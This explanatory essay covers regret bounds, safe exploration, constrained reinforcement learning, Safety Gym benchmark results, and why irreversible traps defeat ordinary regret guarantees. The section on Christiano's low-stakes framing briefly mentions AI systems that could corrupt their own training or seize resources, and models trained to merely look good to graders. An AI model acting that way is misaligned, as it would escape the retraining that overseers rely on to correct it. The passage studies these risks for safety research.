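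The agent has to keep using the worse treatment to rule out the possibility that its true success rate is slightly above 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the rate were that high, this treatment would be the better one, and a consistent agent would have to use it most of the time. After s uses, the odds in favour of the true rate over the higher one are about e^(0.0204 s) to 1. If the agent stops much before the odds reach T to 1, the same data have a probability noticeably above 1/T under the higher rate. If the higher rate were true and those data occurred, the agent would leave the best treatment unused for nearly all of the T rounds. A probability above 1/T multiplied by a loss proportional to T gives more regret than consistency allows. The agent therefore has to continue until the odds are about a million to one, which takes around 680 patients.

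So the 680 uses don't mean the agent was careless. An agent with far fewer would have relied on luck or outside information, and it would do badly if the two treatments were reversed.

The unavoidable regret also depends on how hard the treatments are to tell apart. A treatment that works for only 10% of patients must be tried about 25 times, for a total regret of 12.5. One that works for 59% must be tried about 66,000 times, but each trial adds only 0.01, so the total is about 665. This is fairly comforting for a patient, because the trials that an agent can't avoid are mostly of treatments nearly as good as the best.

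| Rule, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 | Approximate regret in a million rounds |
|---|---|
| Pick one arm at random and keep it | 50,000 |
| Switch after every failure | 44,000 |
| Pull the arm with the better average, but a random arm in 10% of rounds | 5,000 |
| Upper confidence bound, 2002 version | 250 |
| Lai–Robbins bound | 68 |

Later algorithms come very close to the bound. For rewards that vary around their average in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, Ren and Zhang prove a limit on regret of about 79 over a million rounds, compared with a Lai–Robbins figure of about 69. The agent has to know the number of rounds and the size of the noise in advance. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that Thompson's own method matches the Lai–Robbins rate for success-or-failure rewards, which settled whether it was optimal in this sense, a question open since 1933.

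The bound is lower if the agent knows more at the start. If laboratory work had already shown that a treatment can't succeed more than 55% of the time, the imagined world in which it beats 60% would be impossible. The agent could drop the treatment as soon as it was sure that the other one did better than 55%. Some mistakes are therefore unavoidable, but only for an agent that has to learn everything by trial.

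These figures are also averages over many possible runs, and a single run can go much worse. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* reports that under an upper confidence bound algorithm, the chance that regret ends up proportional to the number of rounds shrinks only as an inverse power of that number. Algorithms that don't know in advance how long they will run essentially can't do much better. A hospital runs its trial once, so it might reasonably accept a higher average regret in return for a smaller chance of a very bad run.

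### The worst case, and payoffs without fixed rates

The term 8 ln T / Δ in the logarithmic guarantee goes to infinity as the gap Δ goes to zero. Actual regret stays finite, because an agent that pulls a weaker arm in all T rounds loses only TΔ. The hardest gap is an intermediate one, large enough for the losses to add up but so small that the agent can barely detect it in T rounds. For K arms, the worst-case regret of the best algorithms is of order √(KT), or about 1,400 for two arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants. The loss per round falls from about 0.045 in a run of 1,000 rounds to 0.0014 in a run of a million.

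Nearly the same rate holds even when the arms have no fixed success rates. Suppose an opponent sets the payoff of every arm in every round before play starts, and the benchmark is the single arm with the highest total. The Exp3 algorithm keeps expected regret below √(2TK ln K), or about 1,665 in the same example. It draws its arm at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as an arm's estimated losses grow. Only the pulled arm's payoff is revealed, so the algorithm divides the observed loss by the probability of that pull, which makes the estimates correct on average. The draw must be random because an opponent who could predict each choice could make that choice a bad one every time.

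### When actions change the situation

After a mistake in an MDP, the agent may need many steps to get back to where it was, and the guarantee has to account for those steps. *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the usual measure, the *diameter* D. For each ordered pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages. If D is finite, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the MDP is called *communicating*.

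In 2010 Jaksch, Ortner and Auer proved the standard guarantee for this setting with an algorithm named UCRL2. It applies optimism to whole environments. From its data the agent works out which rewards and transition probabilities are still plausible, picks the most favourable MDP among them and follows the best policy for that MDP until it has collected enough new data to recalculate. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, state the resulting bound for S states and A actions. Leaving out logarithms, regret is at most of order

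D·S·√(A·T).

With 20 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives 400,000 after a million steps, which is 40% of the most that any agent could earn. After 100 million steps it gives 4 million, or 4%. Constants and logarithms make the real guarantee weaker, so it may only become useful after a long run.

Jaksch and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can guarantee regret below about √(D·S·A·T), which is 28,000 in the million-step example. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents an algorithm that reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives the counterpart of the Lai–Robbins bound, which had been an open problem for decades, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*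 (2025) gives an algorithm that attains it. For any communicating MDP, that algorithm's regret is a constant times ln T plus smaller terms, and no consistent algorithm can have a smaller constant.

An environment can count as "communicating" even when recovery is very slow. If a crashed drone spends a month in the repair shop and each step lasts one second, D is at least 2.6 million, and the guarantee is useless for any realistic flight time. If the drone can't be repaired, D is infinite. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that an efficient learner without prior knowledge can't achieve logarithmic regret when D is infinite. A more basic problem is that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics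 via Asking for Help* (2026).

### Is safe exploration just low-regret learning?

One could argue that safety needs no theory of its own if every loss counts toward total regret. This idea came up in a discussion that AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger started about what "safe exploration" means. Hubinger distinguished two kinds of exploration. Within an episode, an agent explores to find out what situation it is in, and ordinary training for reward already encourages this. Across episodes, it explores so that its designers can train a better policy. The designers have to encourage this second kind separately, and it can reduce the reward in the current episode, as when a car crashes and supplies data about crashes. Hubinger proposed defining safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes.

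One commenter suggested treating the whole series of episodes as a single decision process and measuring the learner's regret over all of it. If some outcomes are so harmful that they would dominate total regret, a low-regret algorithm has to avoid them while still gathering information that helps later. Research on safe exploration would then have the same aim as research on learning in general, which is to design low-regret algorithms.

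There is a good deal to be said for this. Suppose each catastrophe in a bandit costs at least C compared with the best arm. No round can have negative regret, so

expected number of catastrophes ≤ expected regret / C.

An agent with a regret of 68 and a C of 1,000 can expect at most 0.068 catastrophes over the whole run. Counting every mistake as regret also works well for ordinary damage. Another participant, who had worked on a set of test environments for safe exploration, noted that a robot arm can crash into a table but can also move in ways that slowly wear out its joints. Designers want less of both, and with regret they don't have to draw a sharp line between accidents and wear. The same participant expected that, for now, anything that lets an agent learn from less experience would also make its exploration safer.

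But the inequality helps only if regret is small compared with C, and a "no-regret" algorithm may not meet that condition. Standard regret guarantees grow with the largest loss possible in one round. If that loss is C instead of 1, the worst-case rate becomes C√(KT), and dividing by C leaves √(KT). With two arms and a million rounds, such a guarantee allows about 1,400 catastrophes. The commenter's argument holds for an algorithm whose regret is less than the loss from a single catastrophe, which is a far stronger requirement than sublinear growth.

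Learning by trial often can't meet this requirement. Rohin Shah pointed out in the same discussion that people who work on safe exploration want, for example, to train a self-driving car without a single collision. They do this by applying what the engineers already know, through human intervention or rules that block certain actions. The regret view can account for this, because such knowledge rules out possible worlds and so lowers the unavoidable regret. But the safety then comes mostly from the knowledge, and an algorithm's regret rate is little evidence of whether the engineers supplied enough of it. The view also requires putting a number on every harm, which is why other researchers separately measure how far an agent exceeds its limit on harm.

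### When no single decision matters much

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, used a regret bound to describe when mistakes are tolerable. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. He wanted to isolate one part of aligning AI systems with human interests, which is finding a good objective to train on. In a low-stakes situation, a few bad decisions on unfamiliar inputs matter very little if the system is trained on the right objective and keeps learning from its mistakes.

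Formally, the system makes T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if it outputs y at step t and an aligned model makes every decision after that. Two more quantities describe the stakes:

- u is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for any two outputs, so it measures the most that one decision can lose.
- k is the retraining delay. Data collected up to step t can affect decisions from step t + k onwards.

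The aim is a total utility within about u·k·√T of what an aligned model would achieve.

To see why this should be possible, write y_t for the system's actual output at step t and y*_t for the aligned model's. The loss from one decision is U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t). But U_t(y_t) already assumes that an aligned model takes over at the next step, so it equals U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}). When we add up the losses, each term cancels against its neighbour, like the sections of a folding telescope:

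[U_1(y*_1) − U_1(y_1)] + … + [U_T(y*_T) − U_T(y_T)] = U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T).

The right-hand side is the utility of acting well throughout, minus the utility the system actually achieves. Suppose an aligned model would achieve 100. The best expected utility still available is 98 after the system's first decision, 97 after the second, and 93 after the third and last. The losses of 2, 1 and 4 add up to 7, the system's total loss.

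This turns one long problem, in which early decisions affect later ones, into T separate decisions whose losses add up. Methods for that kind of problem are well understood. If the loss function is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, then gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model slightly in the direction that reduces its loss, has a regret of order u√T. The delay adds the factor k because a system that starts making a new kind of mistake can repeat it about k times before retraining has any effect, so the damage from one such episode can reach u·k.

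With a billion decisions, each of which can gain or lose at most 1 unit, and a delay of 1,000 decisions, the bound is 1,000 × √1,000,000,000, or about 32 million, ignoring constants. That is 3% of the billion units at stake. But for the first million decisions, the bound is no better than u·T, the total if every decision is as bad as possible. In general, the bound is informative only when T is larger than k².

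If a single decision could instead destroy everything, u is a billion and the bound becomes about 3 × 10¹⁶. That is millions of times more than there is to lose, so the bound guarantees nothing. With the same delay and total value, u has to stay below about 32 for the bound to be less than the total value, and below 0.3 to keep the loss under 1%. Christiano's condition therefore excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Such systems can make k irrelevant, because retraining can't correct a system that controls its own training.

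A low-stakes world can still be unsafe. Christiano describes a society with so many safeguards that no big change can happen quickly, but where things still get worse in thousands of small ways that people can't understand. The regret bound assumes that training uses accurate values of U_t, but in practice some consequences become clear only years later. If the people grading decisions overlook a small harm every time, retraining will preserve it. Christiano therefore settles for a weaker aim in practice, that the system should do as well as an aligned model by its own best estimates.

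The bound also hasn't been proved for neural networks, whose loss functions are far from bowl-shaped, so gradient descent may settle on a solution that isn't the best. Christiano expects a similar result anyway, for two reasons. First, the comparison should be with the best model that training can find, and poor optimization hurts the performance of the aligned model as well as the unaligned one. Second, any satisfactory method of alignment would have to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is roughly what the regret argument needs. He adds that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory, and that he would change his mind if others did not.

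The argument is plausible for errors that show up often in the data, because training gets repeated chances to correct them. Its weak point is that it assumes aligned behaviour is about as easy to learn as the alternatives. If it is much easier to train a model that merely looks good to its graders, the best model that training can produce may be of that kind, and low regret against that benchmark gives no protection. Christiano leaves this problem to whoever designs the training objective. One reader of his proposal later judged that existing techniques are good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved, but conceded that there is nothing close to a formal proof. Even if that judgement is right, it covers only systems that people can retrain before the damage becomes serious.

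## The case for a separate limit on harm

Reward and regret both require the designer to express every harm in the same units as the benefits. For a warehouse robot, that means deciding how many delivered parcels make up for a person's bruised arm. Some researchers think designers should instead decide how much harm is acceptable. The agent then earns as much reward as it can within that limit.

The usual model for this is the *constrained MDP*, an MDP in which the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

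J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

J_r(π) is the expected total reward per episode, J_c(π) is the expected total cost per episode, and d is the limit the designer sets. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it touches something it shouldn't, and d is 25. A policy that averages 26 such steps per episode is unacceptable however many parcels it delivers.

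### Why not just subtract a penalty?

In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for research on safe exploration. They gave two arguments against the simpler approach of subtracting a fixed penalty per unit of harm from the reward.

A designer who knows how safe the agent should be still can't tell which penalty will make it that safe. Suppose a robot can learn four ways of working, and the designer wants at most 20 contacts per episode.

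| Behaviour | Reward | Contacts | Score, penalty 0.2 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 100 | 60 | **88** | 40 | −620 |
| Steer around most obstacles | 80 | 20 | 76 | **60** | −160 |
| Creep | 50 | 5 | 49 | 45 | −10 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With a penalty of 0.2 per contact the robot rushes, and with a penalty of 12 it never leaves its dock. Only a penalty between 0.5 and 2 produces the behaviour the designer wants. But that range depends on the rewards and contacts in the table, which the designer doesn't know before training. If rushing earned 180 instead of 100, no fixed penalty would work, because the robot would rush at penalties below about 2.4, creep between 2.4 and 10, and stand still above 10.

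Experiments show the same sensitivity. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks with 25 fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10. The best penalty varied with the task and with the cost limit. Even the penalty chosen for a given limit left the final average cost above that limit in 7 of 16 cases. In one task, where a four-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit, the chosen penalty gave an average return of about −2,600, while a penalty adjusted during training gave about 3,400. The results with the fixed penalty varied enormously between runs, however. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a search for the largest penalty that still left agents with at least three quarters of their unpenalised return.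 That penalty was 1 in one environment and 30 in two others.

In theory, some penalty makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one, provided the agent may choose at random between behaviours. A limit therefore still implies an exchange rate between harm and reward, but the designer states the acceptable harm and the algorithm finds the rate. The two approaches respond differently when the rewards change. If the reward for rushing doubles to 200, a robot with a penalty of 1 starts to rush, while a robot with a limit of 20 contacts is still not allowed to rush in every episode.

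Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which more caution brings no benefit. A fixed penalty keeps rewarding the robot for avoiding contacts even when it is well past that point, but a limit does not.

Their other argument is that even with the right penalty, the robot starts training without knowing where the obstacles are, and a fixed penalty doesn't keep the damage low while it learns. That is true, but a written limit doesn't keep it low either. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a constrained MDP defines which policies are acceptable without explaining how to explore acceptably. The algorithm therefore has to provide the protection during training. They also point out that standard methods that neither store old experience nor build a model of the environment have to keep running into hazards to learn about them.

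### How algorithms enforce a limit

A *Lagrangian method* keeps the penalty but adjusts it during training. The penalty, written λ, is called the Lagrange multiplier. The method looks for a solution to

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)].

It does so by repeating three steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its average cost.
2. Change the policy slightly to improve reward minus λ times cost.
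3. Replace λ with λ + η·(average cost − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size η determines how fast the penalty changes.

The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under, which can make the agent swing back and forth between behaviours. Suppose the robot always switches to whichever of the four behaviours in the table has the best score, with a limit of 30 contacts per episode, a step size of 0.01 and a starting penalty of 0.45. It rushes and makes 60 contacts per episode, so the penalty rises to 0.75. It then steers around obstacles and makes 20 contacts per episode, so the penalty falls to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.45, and the robot rushes again. Over the four batches it averages exactly 30 contacts per episode, but in one of them it makes twice that many.

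A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually, but *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the same oscillation and overshoot. The standard update reacts only to the excess that has built up over time. The paper adds a term for the current excess and another for how the harm is changing, so the penalty is larger when harm is rising quickly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that a policy trained with a Lagrangian method may break its limit while the penalty is adapting, and that physical systems often need other safeguards.

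*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), tries to respect the limit at every update. It works out a new penalty from scratch each time instead of carrying one over. Write Δ for the proposed change to the policy's parameters, g for the estimated effect of a small change on reward, and b for its effect on cost. In the simplified form that the textbook gives, CPO chooses Δ to maximise

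g·Δ, subject to J_c(current policy) + b·Δ ≤ d and ½ Δᵀ H Δ ≤ δ.

The first condition keeps the predicted cost within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates come from the old policy's data and are reliable only near it. H measures how much a parameter change alters the policy's behaviour. Suppose the robot averages 22 contacts under a limit of 25, and an update is predicted to add 4 units of reward and 5 contacts. CPO can't accept that update, but it could make three fifths of the change, which is predicted to add 2.4 units of reward and 3 contacts. If the smaller update actually adds 6 contacts, the new policy averages 28 and is over the limit.

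A theorem bounds how far one update can exceed the limit, but the bound is above zero. The version of the method with the strongest guarantee takes steps too small to be practical, so people run an approximation of it.

### The Safety Gym study

To compare these methods, Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves through a cluttered area. Its 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards. The robots are a simple one that turns and drives on a flat plane, a wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. The tasks are to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Depending on the environment, the robot must also avoid danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe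 route.

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. Each step with an unsafe contact added a cost of 1, and the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. The study compared two standard algorithms that ignore cost, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) and *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), with a Lagrangian version of each and with CPO. Agents trained for 10 million steps with the simpler robots and 100 million with Doggo. Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's reward and cost, as well as the average cost per step over all of training, which they call the *cost rate*.

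The results below are averages over all 18 environments, with three runs in each. They are relative to PPO, which scores 1 on every measure. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
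| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the reward. CPO kept far more reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that keeps it, so by their standard CPO did worse. They called this surprising because it contradicted the 2017 paper. They attributed it to approximation errors in harder environments than those used before. Achiam, one of Ray's coauthors, was also the lead author of the 2017 paper, which makes the finding more credible.

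Every constrained method failed with the Doggo robot. PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of PPO's. CPO earned 55%, but with slightly more excess cost than PPO, which ignored safety. The study used only three runs per environment and hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues warn against reading the scores as the best each method can do.

### What later benchmarks found

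Later comparisons disagree about CPO. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of robots and tasks and found much the same pattern as in 2019, with Lagrangian methods the safest and CPO-type methods earning more reward. It set the limit at zero, and both kinds of method struggled to avoid violations completely. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports the opposite order. In all seven tasks, CPO was more likely than PPO-Lagrangian to stay safe, but its reward was lower in six of them and below zero in five, so some of that safety may have come from failing to do the task.

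*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated and extended Safety Gym. Its results suggest that using a Lagrangian method matters less for staying within the cost limit than the 2019 study implied. Across 20 navigation tasks, the final policy exceeded the limit in 12 with CPO, 12 with TRPO-Lagrangian and 6 with PPO-Lagrangian. Costs also varied between implementations of the same algorithm. In one button-pressing task, three implementations of CPO ended with costs of 1.6, 3.0 and 3.3 times the limit. A ranking of algorithms by safety is therefore weak evidence unless it holds across several implementations.

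Ji and colleagues also found that the cost swung more widely around the limit during training with PPO-Lagrangian than with CPO, and that the extra terms introduced by Stooke and colleagues reduced the swings. But Spoor and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting the penalty and found that neither was consistently better. The final average cost was over the limit in 4 of 16 cases with the standard update, mostly by a small amount, and in 7 with the version based on Stooke and colleagues' method, including one case with a cost of 27 against a limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of that version, with the term for changes in cost switched off, so they did not test it fully.

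In the experiments in *SteinGate* (2026), Lagrangian methods still stayed above the cost limit for long periods, and CPO stayed close to or above it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) presents a newer method that broke the limit in fewer than 0.5% of episodes in a car task and a Doggo task, with rewards close to the best of the competing methods. Safe walking with Doggo, which no constrained method managed in 2019, therefore now looks possible in simulation. With a racing car, the same method kept violations low only by giving up reward.

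### How to count harm during training

A final policy that meets the limit may have done a lot of damage on the way, so the method of counting matters. The cost rate is

(total cost over all of training) / (total number of steps).

The cost rate is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. Ray and colleagues treat it as a measure of regret for safety because, like cumulative regret, it includes everything that happened while the agent was learning. In Safety Gym, where the limit is a cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode exactly met the limit. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths easier to compare, but a very long run can have a low cost rate despite heavy damage early on.

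The cost rate can also hide oscillation, as Ray and colleagues admit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, explain how the same weakness affects most regret guarantees for Lagrangian methods. Those guarantees limit the signed sum of violations, in which an episode below the limit counts as negative:

signed sum = Σ [J_c(πₖ) − d], while the sum of positive violations = Σ max(0, J_c(πₖ) − d).

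Here πₖ is the policy in episode k. Suppose the limit is 25 and the best policy within it earns 80. The agent uses a reckless policy in one episode and a timid one in the next.

| | Reckless episode | Timid episode | Signed sum | Positive parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 45 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Cost above the limit | +20 | −20 | | |
| Expected reward | 95 | 65 | 0 | 15 |
| Reward below the best safe policy | −15 | +15 | | |

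The agent is perfect by the signed sums, and would remain so if it alternated like this forever, breaking the limit in every second episode. Its cost rate would be exactly 0.025. The reward cancels too, because regret in a constrained MDP compares the agent with the best *safe* policy, and an unsafe policy can earn more than that. Müller and colleagues object that flying a drone extra carefully doesn't make up for crashing it into a wall in the previous episode. They proved that a Lagrangian method with added terms to damp the oscillation can make even the positive sums grow more slowly than the number of episodes, at least in environments with a finite number of states and actions.

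One drawback of counting only positive violations is that an agent making exactly 25 contacts in every episode scores zero. This is why Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs. Which count is better depends on what the cost stands for. Every unit should count if each one is an injury, but only the excess matters if the cost is the temperature of a motor that is undamaged below a certain point.

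All of these counts use expected costs or averages, so they can also hide rare disasters. A policy with no unsafe steps in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth meets a limit of 25 per episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven ways of writing a safety constraint. Some are much stricter, such as requiring the total cost, or the cost at every step, to stay within the limit with probability one. They attribute the popularity of expected total cost partly to convenience. It has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so an algorithm can combine the two with a penalty and use ordinary reinforcement learning. A limit on expected cost can still control rare events if it is low enough. The probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit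 of 0.01 guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain one, while a limit of 25 gives no such guarantee.

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticise existing measures for treating rare, severe harm like frequent, mild harm. They propose measuring how long an agent stays in danger without a break, which they call the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over a stretch of training, sometimes using only the worst batches. In a 50-step episode, an agent whose longest run is 8 steps scores 0.16 and one whose longest run is 3 steps scores 0.06, even if both have about the same number of unsafe steps in total.

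In one test, where an agent has to get near the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it, CPO and a more risk-averse algorithm both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and the other algorithm's was 0.50. The cost rate did not distinguish brief mistakes from long stays in the circle.

But EMCC measures how long a violation lasts, which doesn't always reflect how severe it is. A robot that knocks someone down a staircase in a single time step gets almost the lowest score possible. An agent that no longer avoids danger can also score well. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in the same test because it took a short, straight route through the forbidden area, and its final cost was 9, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the total cost. Where designers can tell in advance which events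 are worse, they can account for severity more directly by giving those events a higher cost.

### Does a limit just move the problem?

Critics object that someone still has to write the cost function, and a designer who forgets to include a harm in the reward could also forget to include it in the cost. On this view, constraints move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another without solving it.

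Ray and colleagues reply that designers don't have to write costs by hand, because the techniques for learning a reward function from human judgements also work for a cost function. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it shouldn't makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse. A reward function for assembling one product is little help in assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

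The point about reuse is plausible, and is an advantage over a penalty, which would need retuning for every new task. But Ray and colleagues offered it as a conjecture and left others to test it. Reuse also doesn't help with a harm that nobody has listed or shown to the learner. A robot with a limit on touching vases but none on blocking a fire exit may block the exit for as long as that brings more reward.

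The designer also has to choose the limit, which may be no easier than choosing a penalty. Spoor and colleagues observe that people often set it arbitrarily. In one of their tasks, tightening the limit lost little reward until it reached about 20, and a great deal below that. In another, each further tightening lost about the same amount of reward. A designer who doesn't know how the limit affects reward can give up a lot of reward for a small gain in safety, or accept a lot of harm that could have been avoided with little loss of reward. Still, people who regulate machines have long experience of setting limits on exposure, speed and force, and very little of setting penalties in units of a robot's reward.

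Ray and colleagues also considered the proposal to define safety as never making a mistake that can't be undone. They rejected it as a general definition because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

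## The case that irreversible mistakes defeat ordinary regret guarantees

In the worked example at the start, an agent that tried a harmful option B lost 20 and then went back to option A. Most regret guarantees depend on the agent being able to recover in this way. A *trap* is a state that permanently lowers the reward an agent can obtain after entering it, such as a crash for a drone that nobody can repair. If an untested action might lead to a trap, and the agent cannot tell beforehand, no algorithm can guarantee that its regret will grow more slowly than time.

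### Heaven or hell

The argument goes back to Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It uses two environments in which the agent's first action determines every later reward. In the first, action 0 leads to heaven, where every later reward is 1, and action 1 leads to hell, where every later reward is 0. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Leike calculates that over m steps, whichever action the agent picks, its regret is 0 in one environment and m in the other. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of m/2 in both, and no agent can do better in the worst case.

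The agent in Hutter's example has to gamble at once. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which one action brings a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, while taking the other even once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. As in Hutter's example, a twin environment swaps the two actions. In the general dilemma that Plaut and colleagues describe, the agent can't neglect an unexplored action because it could lead to paradise, but can't risk trying it because it could lead to disaster.

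An agent that already knows a safe option still can't keep its regret low, as the A/B example shows. Suppose the agent has T rounds and A gives a reward of 0.5 per round, as before. B now either gives 0.6 per round forever or leads to a trap that gives 0 forever.

1. Until the agent tries B, it sees only A's payments, which are the same in both worlds. Whatever rule it follows, it therefore waits equally long before trying B in both (or, if it acts at random, has the same odds of each waiting time).
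2. Let x be the expected fraction of the T rounds that passes before the agent tries B, with x = 1 if it never does.
3. If B is good, the agent loses 0.1 in every round of waiting, so its regret is at least 0.1xT.
4. If B is a trap, the agent loses 0.5 in every round after the wait, so its regret is 0.5(1 − x)T.
5. A longer wait raises the regret in the good world and lowers it in the bad one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 5/6, where both are T/12.

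Every algorithm therefore loses at least T/12 over T rounds in one of the worlds. Its average loss per round there is at least 1/12 however large T is, so no algorithm is no-regret in both worlds.

An agent can limit its worst-case expected regret to T/12 by trying B immediately with probability 1/6 and otherwise never trying it. When B's harm was a single loss of 20, the best probability was 5/6. An upper confidence bound algorithm loses about T/2 if B is a trap, because it starts by pulling every arm once. An agent that never tries B loses at most T/10, so even the best possible algorithm does only slightly better.

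Patience makes no difference here, although it justified larger risks in the earlier calculation for lifetime reward. A trap lasts as long as the benefit would, so the discount factor cancels out. However far ahead the agent looks, it should try B only if it is more than five sixths sure that B is good. An agent with a prior can still make this decision, but it learns nothing about B from A's rewards, so the quality of the decision depends on the prior.

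### How standard theory escapes

Published regret guarantees don't contradict this proof, because they come with assumptions that remove the trap or leave it out of the count.

- Something resets the agent after each episode. If an episode lasts ten rounds, one bad try of B loses at most 5, and the agent knows better in every later episode.
- The agent can always get from any state to any other. If B leads to a repair shop for D rounds, a bad try loses about 0.5D, which becomes negligible as T grows.
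- The agent's mistakes have no effect on what it faces next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that standard online learning judges the agent and its benchmark on the same sequence of inputs. A spam filter that misjudges one message still gets the same next message. If rewards are bounded, a mistake then loses at most one round's worth. (Christiano's low-stakes condition also limits what one decision can lose.)
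- The benchmark is the best policy from wherever the agent now stands, so its earlier mistakes no longer count.

Recent work still relies on these assumptions. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) improves the regret guarantee for constrained MDPs, but only where the agent can travel between all states, except for some that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) allows regions that the agent can't leave once it has entered, or can't revisit once it has left. However, its method requires knowing in advance which states each action can lead to. This is a strong assumption for an unfamiliar environment, since it includes knowing where every point of no return is.

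Whether an environment is forgiving also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Leike calls an environment *recoverable* if an agent that follows the worst policy for t steps and then switches to the best one gets almost as much discounted reward from step t onwards as if it had always followed the best policy, with the difference vanishing as t grows. If a repair takes 100 rounds, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 loses 63% of that reward, but an agent with a factor of 0.9999 loses only 1%. Leike proved that in a recoverable environment, under some conditions on the discounting, an agent that learns to act well from wherever it is also has sublinear regret. With a fixed discount factor, though, an environment may not be recoverable even if the agent can always get back, because recovery would have to get faster as t grows.

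Plaut and colleagues accept that these assumptions can hold in a laboratory. But they object that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after its release, when nobody can reset the patient or the road.

### Regret that forgives the trap

If the benchmark is the best policy from the agent's current state, an agent stuck in a bad state makes no further mistakes. Plaut and colleagues observe that even a trapped agent therefore counts as a success. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) admitted the same about the standard they introduced in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Kosoy describes a version of this benchmark for episodes without resets, which compares the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode alone and treats the agent's earlier behaviour as given.

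The A/B example with 1,000 rounds shows how much this changes.

| | Try B at once | Never try B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret, B good | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary regret, B a trap | 500 | 0 |
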